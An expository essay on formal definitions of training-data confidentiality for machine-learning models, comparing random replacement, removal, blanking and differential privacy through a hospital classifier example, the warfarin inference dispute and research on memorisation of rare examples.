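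Whether the observer knows the replacement label z can make a large difference. Suppose Mr X's label is "unsure", which counts for neither side, the other labels split 50/50, and the hospital breaks ties by tossing a coin. The real classifier then outputs "yes" half the time. Suppose also that z is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. If z is hidden, the reference model's output is averaged over both replacements, so it is also "yes" half the time and the distance is 0. If the observer knows that z is "yes", the reference model always outputs "yes" and the distance is 0.5.

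Villa and colleagues describe a cryptographic game that gives the observer even more power. The observer builds the training set, chooses both candidates for the last entry, then guesses which one the model learned from. A classifier that passes this test for every choice of entries also passes the random-replacement test with the same bound, because a random replacement is a mixture of entries the observer could have chosen.

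### Every training set, or only typical ones?

The majority-vote classifier without noise leaks a label only when the other 100 records are evenly split. If half the population has the label "yes", this happens in about 8% of random samples. If 70% has that label, it happens in about one sample in 77,000. A definition that covers every training set rules out the classifier in both cases, but one that covers only typical training sets might allow it.

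Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2011) propose a definition of the second kind in *Random Differential Privacy*. It is one of the published definitions closest to random replacement. They draw the training set from the population, replace one entry with a fresh draw from the same population, and limit the ratio between the probabilities of any output before and after the replacement. The limit may fail for a small fraction γ of the draws.

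They use this freedom to publish more accurate tables of counts. Ordinary differential privacy adds noise to every cell of a table, including empty ones. Their method leaves empty cells at exactly zero as long as γ is at least 2k/n, for k cells and n people. With 100 cells and 10,000 people, γ has to be at least 0.02. The error then grows with the number of occupied cells instead of the total number, a big improvement for a mostly empty table.

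However, the limit fails specifically for patients who are alone in a cell. The published value would be exactly zero without that person, but with them it shows that the cell is occupied. In a table of diagnoses, this would be the only patient with a rare disease, who may have the most to lose. Hall and colleagues call their proposal a "radical weakening" and do not suggest replacing differential privacy with it.

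Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, go further and average over both the training set and the replacement. They measure the difference between distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. In simulations of two simple tasks, estimating a mean and fitting a line, their measure was orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case one. They consider its low sensitivity to outliers an advantage, because strange datasets that hardly ever occur can make a worst-case guarantee too weak to be useful.

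This is a reasonable way to describe an ordinary patient's protection, but it is less convincing as a definition of security because it assumes that the entries are independent draws from the population. An attacker who can add records to the training set could create an even split on purpose, and a guarantee for typical samples would not apply. A hospital that collects all its own data might accept that risk, but a company that trains on whatever its users upload probably shouldn't.

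### Where the definition comes from

It is unclear who first proposed the random-replacement definition. It does not appear in two broad surveys of AI safety research from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The security chapter of the institute's 2017 map of the field only recommends differential privacy in passing. The security section of its earlier *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* covers software flaws, intrusion detection and cyberattacks.

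The definition's ingredients do appear in the research literature, in different combinations:

| Definition | What changes | What replaces it | Which training sets | How it measures the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasiviswanathan and Smith | One entry | A fixed default value | All | Distance between beliefs |
| Total variation privacy | One entry | Any other entry | All | Total variation distance |
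| Hall and colleagues | One entry | A draw from the population | All but a fraction γ | Ratio of probabilities |
| Wang and colleagues | One entry | A draw from the population | Average | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
| Zhao and colleagues | A piece of text | A placeholder | All | Ratio, with a small allowance |

*Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* (Kalavasis, Moran and colleagues, 2023) also uses total variation distance, but it redraws the whole training set and requires the distance between the two resulting distributions over models to be small on average. If that average is τ, redrawing a single entry changes the distribution by at most 2τ on average, because the distributions for the original and altered training sets are each an average of τ away from the distribution for a third, independent set.

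Total variation privacy is the closest match to the random-replacement definition when that definition must hold for every training set. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) credits total variation privacy to a 2014 paper by Barber and Duchi and notes that it is strictly weaker than differential privacy. A classifier that meets total variation privacy with bound τ also meets the random-replacement definition with bound τ. Conversely, a classifier meets total variation privacy with bound 2τ if it meets the random-replacement definition with bound τ for every training set, with replacements drawn from the population and an observer who sees all the parameters.

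## Why compare with a random replacement?

All these definitions measure a leak by comparing the real model with a reference model, so the choice of reference determines what counts as a leak. To protect Mr X, the hospital could compare its classifier with one trained after replacing his entry with a random one, one trained without his entry, one trained after blanking it, or no classifier at all.

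| Reference | What counts as a leak | What an observer may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Anything the model reveals about Mr X, including facts about people like him | Nothing new about him |
| Entry removed | What his entry contained, that it was there, and the exact number of entries | Facts about the population |
| Entry blanked | What his entry contained | Facts about the population, and that there was an entry |
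| Entry replaced at random | What his entry contained, and that it was his | Facts about the population, and the number of entries |

Removal, blanking and random replacement often give the same answer. In the majority-vote hospital, Mr X's "yes" decides the vote because the other 100 labels split evenly. If the hospital removes his record or blanks his label, the vote ties and a coin toss settles it. If it replaces his label at random, the new label decides the vote. Each reference model reports "yes" half the time, so the distance from the real classifier is 0.5 in all three cases. The answers differ when the hospital publishes something besides the vote.

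### Comparing with no model

An observer with no model sees nothing, so the definition has no second distribution to compare. It can only measure how much better the observer guesses with the model than without it. Kifer and colleagues describe this as the traditional approach to protecting published statistics. They reject it because it counts anything an observer learns from the statistics about people in general as a violation, as Dwork's smoker example illustrates.

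Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, add that the developer could do nothing about such a violation. A useful model makes accurate predictions for people outside its training set, so by this standard it violates the privacy of people its developer has never heard of. They call this "spooky action at a distance".

### Removing the entry

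Removal is probably what most people have in mind when they ask what a model would be like without their data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, uses it to define the memorisation of a label. For an entry with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[A(D) labels xᵢ as yᵢ] − Pr[A(D∖i) labels xᵢ as yᵢ],

where D∖i is the training set without entry i. Suppose 95% of training runs that include Mr X's X-ray produce a model that labels it correctly, but only 30% of runs without it do. The memorisation is then 0.65. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when this value exceeds some constant, such as 0.5. If the other X-rays already teach the model how to label his, both probabilities are high and the value is close to 0.

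Labelling Mr X's X-ray correctly is one of the many events that the total variation distance covers, so the distance between the models trained with and without his entry is at least 0.65. It could be larger, because a model might depend on his X-ray in ways that don't affect how it labels that X-ray.

On average, memorisation equals the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. A classifier that labels 98% of its training images correctly but only 78% of new ones has an average memorisation of about 0.2. (Feldman also argues that accurate classifiers need some memorisation.)

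Removal is also the standard for machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget some of its data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) survey ways developers could extend this right to trained models. In exact unlearning, the developer deletes the entry and trains again from scratch. This takes a lot of computation, so one method splits the data into blocks, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. To delete an entry, the developer then retrains only the model for its block.

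Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead, and the result should be close to what retraining would have produced. A version called certified removal requires that, for every set S of models,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[U(A(D), D, i) ∈ S] / Pr[A(D∖i) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε,

where U is the unlearning procedure. The smaller ε is, the closer the match.

Retraining is a sensible response to a deletion request, but it does not guarantee confidentiality. The hospital unlearned Mr X's pneumonia record perfectly, yet anyone who saw the scores before and after retraining could infer his diagnosis.

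Removing a record has a drawback as a reference for confidentiality because it changes the number of records. Suppose the hospital announces that it trained its classifier on 101 records. For the reference model, the announced number would be 100, so an observer could always tell the two apart, and the distance would be 1, the maximum. To meet the definition, the hospital would have to hide or blur the number, even though it usually reveals nothing about anybody. With random replacement, the number is 101 in both cases.

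The number of entries in a training set is occasionally revealing. An observer who knows that 100 other people attended a clinic, and suspects that Mr X did too, learns a lot from the number 101. A clinic worried about this has good reason to prefer a guarantee for removal, which also implies one for random replacement. If removing an entry from any training set changes the distribution over models by at most τ, replacing an entry changes it by at most 2τ, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. A guarantee for random replacement does not imply one for removal, since a classifier can satisfy the former while its developer publishes the exact number of entries.

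### Blanking the entry

Blanking keeps the number of entries the same and erases what one of them contained. Zhao and colleagues do this to a secret piece of text x, such as a social security number. Let D′ be the training set D with their placeholder, a mask token, in place of x. The secret is (ε, δ)-confidential if, for every D that contains it and every set S of models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

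For example, if ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, training on the real number makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely than training on the mask does.

The inequality comes from differential privacy, but Zhao and colleagues apply it to fewer pairs of training sets because they want to hide only the secret, not the whole email. Protecting one email at a time would also not be enough if the same number appeared in twenty emails.

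Software that detects secrets misses some of them, so Zhao and colleagues combine masking with other precautions:

1. They mask repeated copies of a sentence, so that fewer copies of a secret survive.
2. They run a detector and mask whatever it flags.
3. They use a second, more cautious detector to set aside sentences that might still contain a secret, along with those that already have a mask.
4. They train normally on the remaining sentences, and add random noise when training on the ones they set aside.

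The noisy training gives each secret some value of ε by itself. If the detector misses a fraction m of secrets, masking reduces this value, for a secret drawn at random, to

ln(1 + m(e^ε − 1)).

This works because D and D′ become identical whenever the detector catches the secret, so an observer can gain only from the misses. With ε = 1 and m = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.16. Zhao and colleagues report 0.12 in their experiments, where they hold δ fixed. (Masking shrinks δ too, which leaves room to lower ε further.)

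However, this improvement is an average over secrets. Zhao and colleagues also show that ε is 0 for a secret the detector catches and unchanged for one it misses. Someone who writes their number in a format the detector doesn't recognise gets no benefit from its 90% success rate.

Blanking also causes a problem for a classifier because a blank looks unlike any real entry. Suppose the majority-vote hospital also publishes its number of incomplete records, which is zero. Blanking Mr X's label raises this number to one, so the distance rises from 0.5 to 1, although the number reveals nothing about his diagnosis. Blanking his X-ray would distort the comparison much as uniform noise does. A random draw from the population avoids these distortions because it is an ordinary entry. Replacing the whole entry with such a draw also hides whose entry it was.

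### The warfarin dispute

Researchers have disagreed about which reference to use in the case of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and some patients need ten times the dose others do. The right dose depends partly on two genes, so researchers used patients' records to build a formula that predicts the dose from genes, age, height and other details.

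In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) used such a formula in reverse, to infer a patient's gene variant from the dose. Their attacker knows the patient's actual dose and background, but not which of three variants of the gene VKORC1 the patient has. The attacker enters each variant into the formula and compares the predicted dose with the actual one. The attacker then picks the most probable variant, allowing for how common each one is.

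Always guessing the most common variant is right for 36% of patients. The attack raised this by up to 22 percentage points, to about 58%, for the 2,644 patients whose records were used to build the formula. It was only about 5 points less accurate than a model built specifically to predict the gene. For 853 patients whose records were not used, the attack was about 3 points less accurate than for those whose records were. For the other gene, CYP2C9, it did no better than guessing the most common variant.

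Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in 2016 that such an inference is not necessarily a privacy breach. As Shokri and colleagues present his objection, the link between gene and dose is a scientific fact about all patients, whether or not their records were used to create the formula.

The two sides measured the leak against different baselines. It is 22 points compared with having no formula, and about 3 points compared with what the formula reveals about patients outside the training set. McSherry's objection therefore accounts for most of the attack's success, but not for those 3 points. Fredrikson and colleagues still found a difference, on average, when they divided the patients in 100 other ways.

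Shokri and colleagues downplay this difference because attackers can measure it only if they already know which records were in the training set. That is a weak reason to ignore it, because a patient's record can help an attacker guess correctly even if the attacker never learns it was in the training set.

### Training patients and everyone else

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turn this comparison into a general measure. A referee trains a model and tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a patient from the training set or from the population. The attacker gets access to the model and some information about the patient, and has to guess a sensitive attribute. The attribute advantage is

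Pr[correct guess | training patient] − Pr[correct guess | patient from the population].

This is a difference between two success rates, unlike the advantage in a distinguishing game. For VKORC1 it is roughly 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03.

Random replacement limits the attribute advantage. If the hospital replaces a training patient with a random one, the original patient becomes an outsider to the resulting reference model, just like someone picked from the population. The attribute advantage is therefore the average difference between the attacker's success rates against the real and reference models. A correct guess is an event the definition covers, so if the approximate form holds with bound τ, the attribute advantage is at most τ, though the definition doesn't limit either success rate on its own.

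Yeom and colleagues work out a simple case with two equally common variants of a gene. The formula's errors follow a bell curve, and the attacker picks the variant whose predicted dose is closer to the real one. Suppose the two predictions differ by 10 mg a week, and the standard deviation of the error is 2.5 mg for training patients and 5 mg for everyone else. The attacker is then right about 98% of training patients and 84% of others, an advantage of 0.14. If the predictions differed by 40 mg, the attacker would be right about almost everyone in both groups, and the advantage would be almost 0. An attacker can therefore use a model to infer almost every patient's genotype and still have an attribute advantage close to 0.

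Yeom and colleagues considered comparing the attacker with the best guesser who has no model. By that measure, this case would be a large leak. They decided against it because a more accurate model would then appear to leak more, even if it revealed no more about training patients than about anyone else.

They acknowledge that, under their own measure, an attacker can raise the advantage by deliberately guessing wrong whenever a patient seems to be an outsider. But an attacker who can do this can partly tell who was in the training set, which is itself a leak.

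On the warfarin data, Yeom and colleagues found that the attribute advantage rose with overfitting, that is, as the errors on new patients grew relative to those on training patients. They also found an attack that worked better than running the formula backwards. It completed the patient's record with each possible variant, kept the variants for which the model's error was suspiciously small, and chose the most common of these.

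### Harm from permitted inferences

Patients may not care whether information about them was learned from their own records or from the population. If an insurer infers a woman's genotype, she is no better off because it could have done the same to a stranger. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, likewise argue that learning about one person from other people's records can disclose private information, even though differential privacy does not count this as a violation.

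*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) defends the distinction against a working paper on the US census by Kenny and others. Kenny's group predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and locations. The predictions were as accurate with the Census Bureau's new differentially private data as with the 2010 data, so they doubted that the new system protected everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues reply that calling such a prediction a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack". They argue that the prediction is not really about the individual, since it can change when a voter moves across the country or changes her name.

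This reply is convincing when the pattern is already public knowledge, as with smoking and cancer, but less so when an attacker could not have found the pattern without the model. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, used Texas hospital records to test how much this matters. Their attacker picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from a set of candidates. An attacker with 5,000 similar records to learn from got 62% of these picks right without the model and 64% with full access to it, a difference well within the margin of error. An attacker with only 50 similar records got 24% right without the model and 50% with it.

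The model therefore added almost nothing for a well-informed attacker but doubled the accuracy of a poorly informed one. So Jayaraman and Evans measure what the attacker gains from having the model, whether or not the victim's record was in the training set. The attribute advantage could be near zero despite this gain.

They are right that people can be worse off, but no rule about a single entry can prevent it, as with the network that predicted sexual orientation. An attacker can use the model on someone who has no entry to remove, blank or replace. Mr X does have an entry, but the model would learn the same pattern from the other patients' records without it. The experiments by Jayaraman and Evans support this, since neither taking vulnerable records out of the training set nor training with differential privacy removed the risk.

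Blurring the pattern itself does help, but it can make the model useless. Fredrikson and colleagues built differentially private versions of the warfarin formula by adding noise. At an ε of 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about 5 points better than guessing the most common variant. With so few patients, the noise that hid individual records also blurred the link between gene and dose. (With many more patients, the same ε would require relatively less noise, and the link would become visible again.)

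Doctors need that link too. In simulated clinical trials, versions with an ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under standard practice, which starts every patient on the same dose. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that when privacy and usefulness conflict this directly, it may be best to restrict who can use the model.

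## Can a useful classifier meet the definition?

A classifier can meet the exact form for every training set only if it ignores its training data. Such a classifier might still be useful, for instance if a radiologist wrote its rules by hand, but it cannot learn from the hospital's records. The approximate form allows learning, provided τ is not too small.

### Replacing every entry

Suppose the exact form holds for every training set. Take any training set D = (d₁, …, dₙ) and replace its entries one at a time:

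1. Replace d₁ with a random entry z₁. By the exact form, the observer's view keeps the same distribution.
2. Replace d₂ with another random entry z₂. The training set now contains z₁, but the exact form holds for every training set, so it holds whatever z₁ turned out to be. The distribution stays the same again.
3. Continue until all n entries are random.

It follows that V(A(d₁, …, dₙ)) has the same distribution as V(A(z₁, …, zₙ)). None of the hospital's records appear in the second expression, so every training set leads to the same distribution. A hospital where every patient has pneumonia would publish the same classifier, on average, as one where nobody does. Restricting observers to labels would not help, because the labels the radiologist needs would then be independent of the data.

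In the approximate form, each replacement changes the distribution by at most τ, so all n change it by at most nτ. For n = 1,000 and τ = 0.000001, that is 0.001. Suppose there are two equally common diagnoses, and the hospital keeps each X-ray but randomises its diagnosis. After 1,000 replacements, the diagnoses are unrelated to the X-rays. Unless the algorithm has built-in information about X-rays, a model trained on this data is right half the time, so a model trained on the real diagnoses can be right at most 50.1% of the time.

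The same reasoning shows how large τ has to be. Suppose the majority-vote hospital wants its classifier to report "yes" at least 99% of the time when all 101 labels are "yes", and at most 1% of the time when they are all "no". The classifiers trained on these two sets of labels are each within 101τ of the one trained on random labels, so they are within 202τ of each other. The hospital therefore needs 202τ ≥ 0.98, so τ must be at least about 0.005.

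### What the proof needs

The proof requires the definition to hold for every position and every training set that the replacements might produce, not just for the hospital's actual records. With 71 "yes" labels out of 101, no single label can change the majority, so the distance is 0 for every patient. But if the hospital keeps replacing labels with coin tosses, the vote will probably get close to a tie, and then a single label can change the result.

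A definition that covers only typical training sets also allows learning. A majority vote almost always reports "yes" in a hospital where 70% of the population has that label, and "no" in one where 30% does. Replacing a single training example hardly ever changes the result in either hospital, yet the classifier has learned which label is more common.

The same trick fails if the definition is not restricted to typical training sets. If one learner serves both hospitals, each replacing records with draws from its own population, the proof shows that every training set the first hospital could produce gives the same distribution over models. The same is true of the second hospital. Any list of 101 labels could come from either hospital, although with very different probabilities, so the two distributions must be identical. In the approximate form, they can differ by at most 2nτ. The argument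 also extends to a chain of populations, as long as each one shares a possible training set with the next.

### Cats and dogs

Villa and colleagues prove a similar result for their game, in which the observer supplies n − 1 training entries and both candidates for the last one. Let α be the largest advantage any observer can achieve in it. (Villa and colleagues write it as ε, which is also the usual symbol for a different quantity in differential privacy.)

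Their example is a classifier that labels pictures as cats or dogs. The observer starts with n correctly labelled pictures and flips their labels one at a time. In game i, the first i − 1 pictures are labelled wrongly and those after picture i are labelled correctly. The two candidates are picture i with its right label and with its wrong one. The observer shows the finished model a new picture and bases the guess on whether the model labels it correctly.

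Since no observer's advantage exceeds α, flipping one label changes the model's chance of a correct answer by at most 2α. Flipping all n changes it by at most 2nα. Now let p be the accuracy of a model trained on the right labels. A model trained on the wrong labels should learn the reversed task equally well, so it gives the wrong answer with probability p and the right one with probability 1 − p. The difference between the two models is 2p − 1, so

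2p − 1 ≤ 2nα, and therefore p ≤ ½ + nα.

The bound assumes that the training algorithm treats the two labels alike, as Villa and colleagues acknowledge. It does not apply if the developer starts with a model that already associates the label "cat" with cats.

The proof also depends on letting the observer supply wrong labels. Suppose one population always labels cats "a" and dogs "b", and another does the reverse. No training set could come from both. An algorithm with a built-in cat detector could use the first entry to find out what cats are called, then label everything accordingly. Replacing entries with others from the same population would never change the result, so the algorithm would meet the exact form of the definition in both populations, even though it learns from its data which label means cat. It fails the definition with Villa and colleagues' observer, who can mislabel the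 first picture. It would also fail if the two populations contained occasional labelling mistakes, because each could then produce the other's training sets.

Villa and colleagues conclude that existing approaches to the confidentiality of training data "fundamentally conflict with completeness", their term for a system behaving as it should. This is true by the standards of cryptography, which require an advantage to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. If α were 2⁻¹²⁸, a classifier trained on a billion pictures would have an accuracy of 50% to more than 25 decimal places.

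But those standards are far stricter than a classifier needs. Once nα reaches ½, the bound no longer limits accuracy. For 1,000 pictures this happens at α = 0.0005, when the observer wins 50.05% of the games, and for a million pictures at α = 0.0000005. The theorem therefore does not show that a classifier must choose between being useful and keeping the observer's advantage small.

Encryption can meet the stricter standard because a longer key reduces the adversary's advantage without making the message less useful to its recipient. A classifier has no equivalent of a longer key. If training on 1,000 correctly labeled pictures gives it an accuracy of 95%, flipping all the labels should reduce its accuracy to 5%. At least one of the flips must then lower accuracy by 0.09 percentage points or more.

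An advantage of 0.0005 can be harmful, since an algorithm that publishes one random patient's record has exactly this advantage when there are 1,000 patients. But this does not make confidentiality and learning incompatible.

### Rare cases

Under the bound of ½ + nα, each record needs only a tiny influence when there is enough data, so confidentiality seems easy to achieve. Feldman argues that the best possible accuracy is much harder to reconcile with confidentiality, because it requires some records to have a large influence.

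Suppose patients fall into many groups, each with its own kind of X-ray, and the classifier can predict a group's diagnosis reliably only after training on a patient from that group. If a few groups are common and many are rare (a long tail), many groups will have exactly one patient in the training set. When such a group makes up about 1/n of the population, memorising that patient's diagnosis improves overall accuracy by about 1/n. When the patient is an outlier, memorising the diagnosis improves accuracy by almost nothing. A single example is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so the most accurate classifier memorises both.

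Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error rate:

error ≥ best possible error + c · (expected number of lone examples the classifier gets wrong).

A lone example is the only one from its group. If f is the frequency of a randomly chosen group,

c = E[f²(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[f(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹].

A group with frequency f appears exactly once with probability nf(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹, so c is the average frequency of the groups that appear once.

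Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are alone in their group, and c is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%. A classifier that guesses the labels of lone examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07 to the best possible error rate, for a total of about 22%.

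A small τ forces the classifier to guess in this way. Random replacement removes the group's only example, so the reference model labels that example correctly with probability 0.1. Under the approximate form, the real classifier can do so with probability at most 0.1 + τ. Feldman's formula then gives an extra error of at least about 0.08 × (0.9 − τ), which is 7.2 percentage points at τ = 0, 6.4 at τ = 0.1 and 3.2 at τ = 0.5. A hospital with data like these can get close to the best accuracy only if anyone who has a rare patient's X-ray can submit it and learn the diagnosis.

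Feldman extends the argument to data with some wrong labels. The classifier should still memorise a lone example's label if that label is more likely than any other to be right, even though this means memorising some mistakes. The benefit is smaller when the label is less certain. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says that memorisation may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far some of the theoretical results in this area apply to typical datasets. That doubt is reasonable, because a real classifier can often label a rare X-ray correctly from its resemblance to common ones.

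### How much memorisation helps in practice

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on three standard image datasets. For each dataset, they trained between 2,000 and 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. This avoided retraining a network without each image in turn, which would have taken millions of training runs.

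About 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them all reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images reduced it by about 2.6.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs of images in which a memorised training image made networks at least 15 percentage points more accurate on a test image. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They found only 35 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that vary much less. Most of the affected test images depended on just one training image. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the affected test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

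This is strong evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence that it is large. The most influential pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set, although such pairs made up less than a fifth of the total. On ImageNet, removing the memorised images, a third of the data, lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points more than removing the same number of random images.

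*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) seems to suggest the opposite. It ranked ImageNet examples by self-influence, an estimate of how much each example affects the model's performance on itself. Removing the examples with the lowest self-influence reduced accuracy more than removing those with the highest. The two studies used different estimates and comparisons, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but common examples clearly matter a great deal too.

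More recent experiments suppress memorisation deliberately. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a second, random label. They added a small layer to predict this label from the network's internal representation of the image. Random labels are unrelated to what the images show, so the layer can succeed only if the representation identifies individual images. On ImageNet, it eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels.

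Becker and colleagues then trained the network to make this extra layer fail. Accuracy on new ImageNet images rose by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, which seems to be evidence against Feldman's theory. But accuracy fell on CIFAR-100 and did not improve on small subsets of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet in which some categories have few images, the network could no longer recognise those categories. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation hurts when examples are plentiful and helps when there are too few, which fits Feldman's argument well.

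The gain in accuracy on ImageNet also does not show that a network can be confidential without losing accuracy. Suppressing memorisation in the network's last layer moved some of it to earlier layers, where an observer with all the parameters might still find it. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation in every layer, the gain disappeared.

Collecting more examples of rare cases is a more promising way to reduce memorisation. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study a learner that must tell whether a point described by d numbers belongs to a particular cluster. With one example from the cluster, an accurate learner must retain on the order of d bits about its training data, beyond what it needs to know about the cluster itself. With k examples, this falls to the order of d/k. For d = 10,000, ten examples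 instead of one reduce the requirement from roughly 10,000 bits to 1,000, ignoring constant factors. In another version of the problem, where all members of a cluster share exact values of certain features, the requirement falls much faster, in proportion to d/4ᵏ.

This is little help to a hospital that has one patient with a rare disease and does not expect to find nine more. Forgetting that patient could also reduce the model's accuracy more than Feldman's formula suggests. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of features.

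Differential privacy also reduces accuracy more on some images than on others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. With ordinary training, the networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images. With differentially private training at ε = 8, they were markedly less accurate on the atypical ones. So if the hospital prevents memorisation, its classifier is worse at diagnosing people with unusual X-rays, but if it allows memorisation, their records are the most exposed.

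### Choosing a tolerance

A usable definition needs a tolerance above zero, and somebody has to choose it. The majority-vote hospital could meet such a definition by letting the probability of reporting "yes" rise from 0 to 1 in w equal steps, centred on a tie, instead of switching from "no" to "yes" at 51 votes. Replacing one label with a coin toss would then change this probability by at most 1/(2w), whatever the other labels are.

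| Steps (w) | τ | Chance of reporting "yes" with 55 of 101 votes | Chance with 71 of 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary majority vote) | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 21 | 0.024 | 71% | 100% |
| 101 | 0.005 | 54% | 70% |

With 101 steps, the classifier in effect outputs the diagnosis of a random patient. With 21 steps, it outputs the majority diagnosis whenever the vote is clear, and τ is still about a twentieth of its value for the ordinary vote. This hospital can therefore have a useful classifier that meets the approximate form for every possible training set, though it will give some wrong answers when the vote is close.

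No theorem determines how many wrong answers are acceptable. The hospital benefits from accuracy while the patients in its training set bear the risk of exposure, so the hospital has a conflict of interest if it alone chooses τ. Developers who state a tolerance usually use the differential privacy parameters ε and δ instead of τ.

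## How does differential privacy relate to the definition, and how is a model trained to meet it?

Differential privacy limits how much any one training entry can change the probability of any result. Kasiviswanathan and Smith define it for two training sets, D and D′, that have the same size and differ in one entry. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of models,

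Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is 0, the two probabilities are within a factor of e^ε of each other, because the inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. That factor is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 2,981 when ε is 8.

The other parameter, δ, allows exceptions. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) treats it as the probability of a failure, which could mean plainly revealing one or a few training entries. The University of Waterloo's lecture slides *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2024) therefore require δ to be less than 1/n for n entries. For example, an algorithm that publishes one of n patients' records at random has ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

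When ε = 0, the inequality limits the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio, so total variation privacy with bound τ is the same as (0, τ)-differential privacy.

In the majority-vote hospital, two classifiers can have almost the same τ but very different values of ε. In one, the probability of reporting "yes" rose from 0 to 1 in 21 equal steps, which gave a τ of 0.024. At the first step, one more "yes" label raises the probability from 0 to 1/21. The ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, so no finite ε is large enough unless δ is at least 1/21, which is almost five times 1/n.

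Suppose the hospital instead reports "yes" with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2(k − 50.5))),

where k is the number of "yes" labels. Changing one label now changes the probability of either report by a factor of at most e^0.2, so ε is 0.2 and δ is 0. The value of τ hardly moves, at 0.025. With 55 "yes" labels the classifier reports "yes" 71% of the time, as before, and with 71 it does so 98% of the time instead of always. The hospital gets a finite ε by accepting a small chance of a wrong report even when the vote is one-sided.

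### From random replacement to differential privacy and back

The random-replacement definition can limit a ratio too. Fix every entry except the one in position i. Let Pₓ(S) be the probability that training produces a model in S when that entry is x. Let R(S) be the average of P_z(S) over random replacements z, which is the corresponding probability for the reference model. The ratio form of the definition requires

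e^(−ε) · R(S) ≤ Pₓ(S) ≤ e^ε · R(S)

for every set S, every position, every value of x and every choice of the other entries.

An ε-differentially private algorithm meets this condition with the same ε:

1. By differential privacy, Pₓ(S) ≤ e^ε · P_z(S) for every possible replacement z.
2. Averaging over z leaves the left side alone and turns the right side into e^ε · R(S), which gives the upper limit.
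3. Differential privacy also gives P_z(S) ≤ e^ε · Pₓ(S), and averaging this over z gives the lower limit.

The argument holds for any distribution of replacements, so a developer who has proved differential privacy doesn't have to decide whether to draw the random entry from the population or from somewhere else.

In the other direction, ε doubles. If the ratio form holds for two values x and y, then

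Pₓ(S) ≤ e^ε · R(S) ≤ e^(2ε) · P_y(S).

R(S) is the same for both values because random replacement erases whatever was in position i. The ratio form with ε therefore implies differential privacy with 2ε.

When the 101-record hospital flips its report with probability 0.25 and the other labels are tied, the classifier reports "yes" with probability 0.75 or 0.25, depending on Mr X's label. The reference model reports "yes" with probability 0.5. The largest ratio between the classifier's and the reference model's probabilities is 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the ratio form holds with ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The ratio between the classifier's probabilities under the two labels is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so differential privacy holds with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which is less than double the ε for the ratio form.

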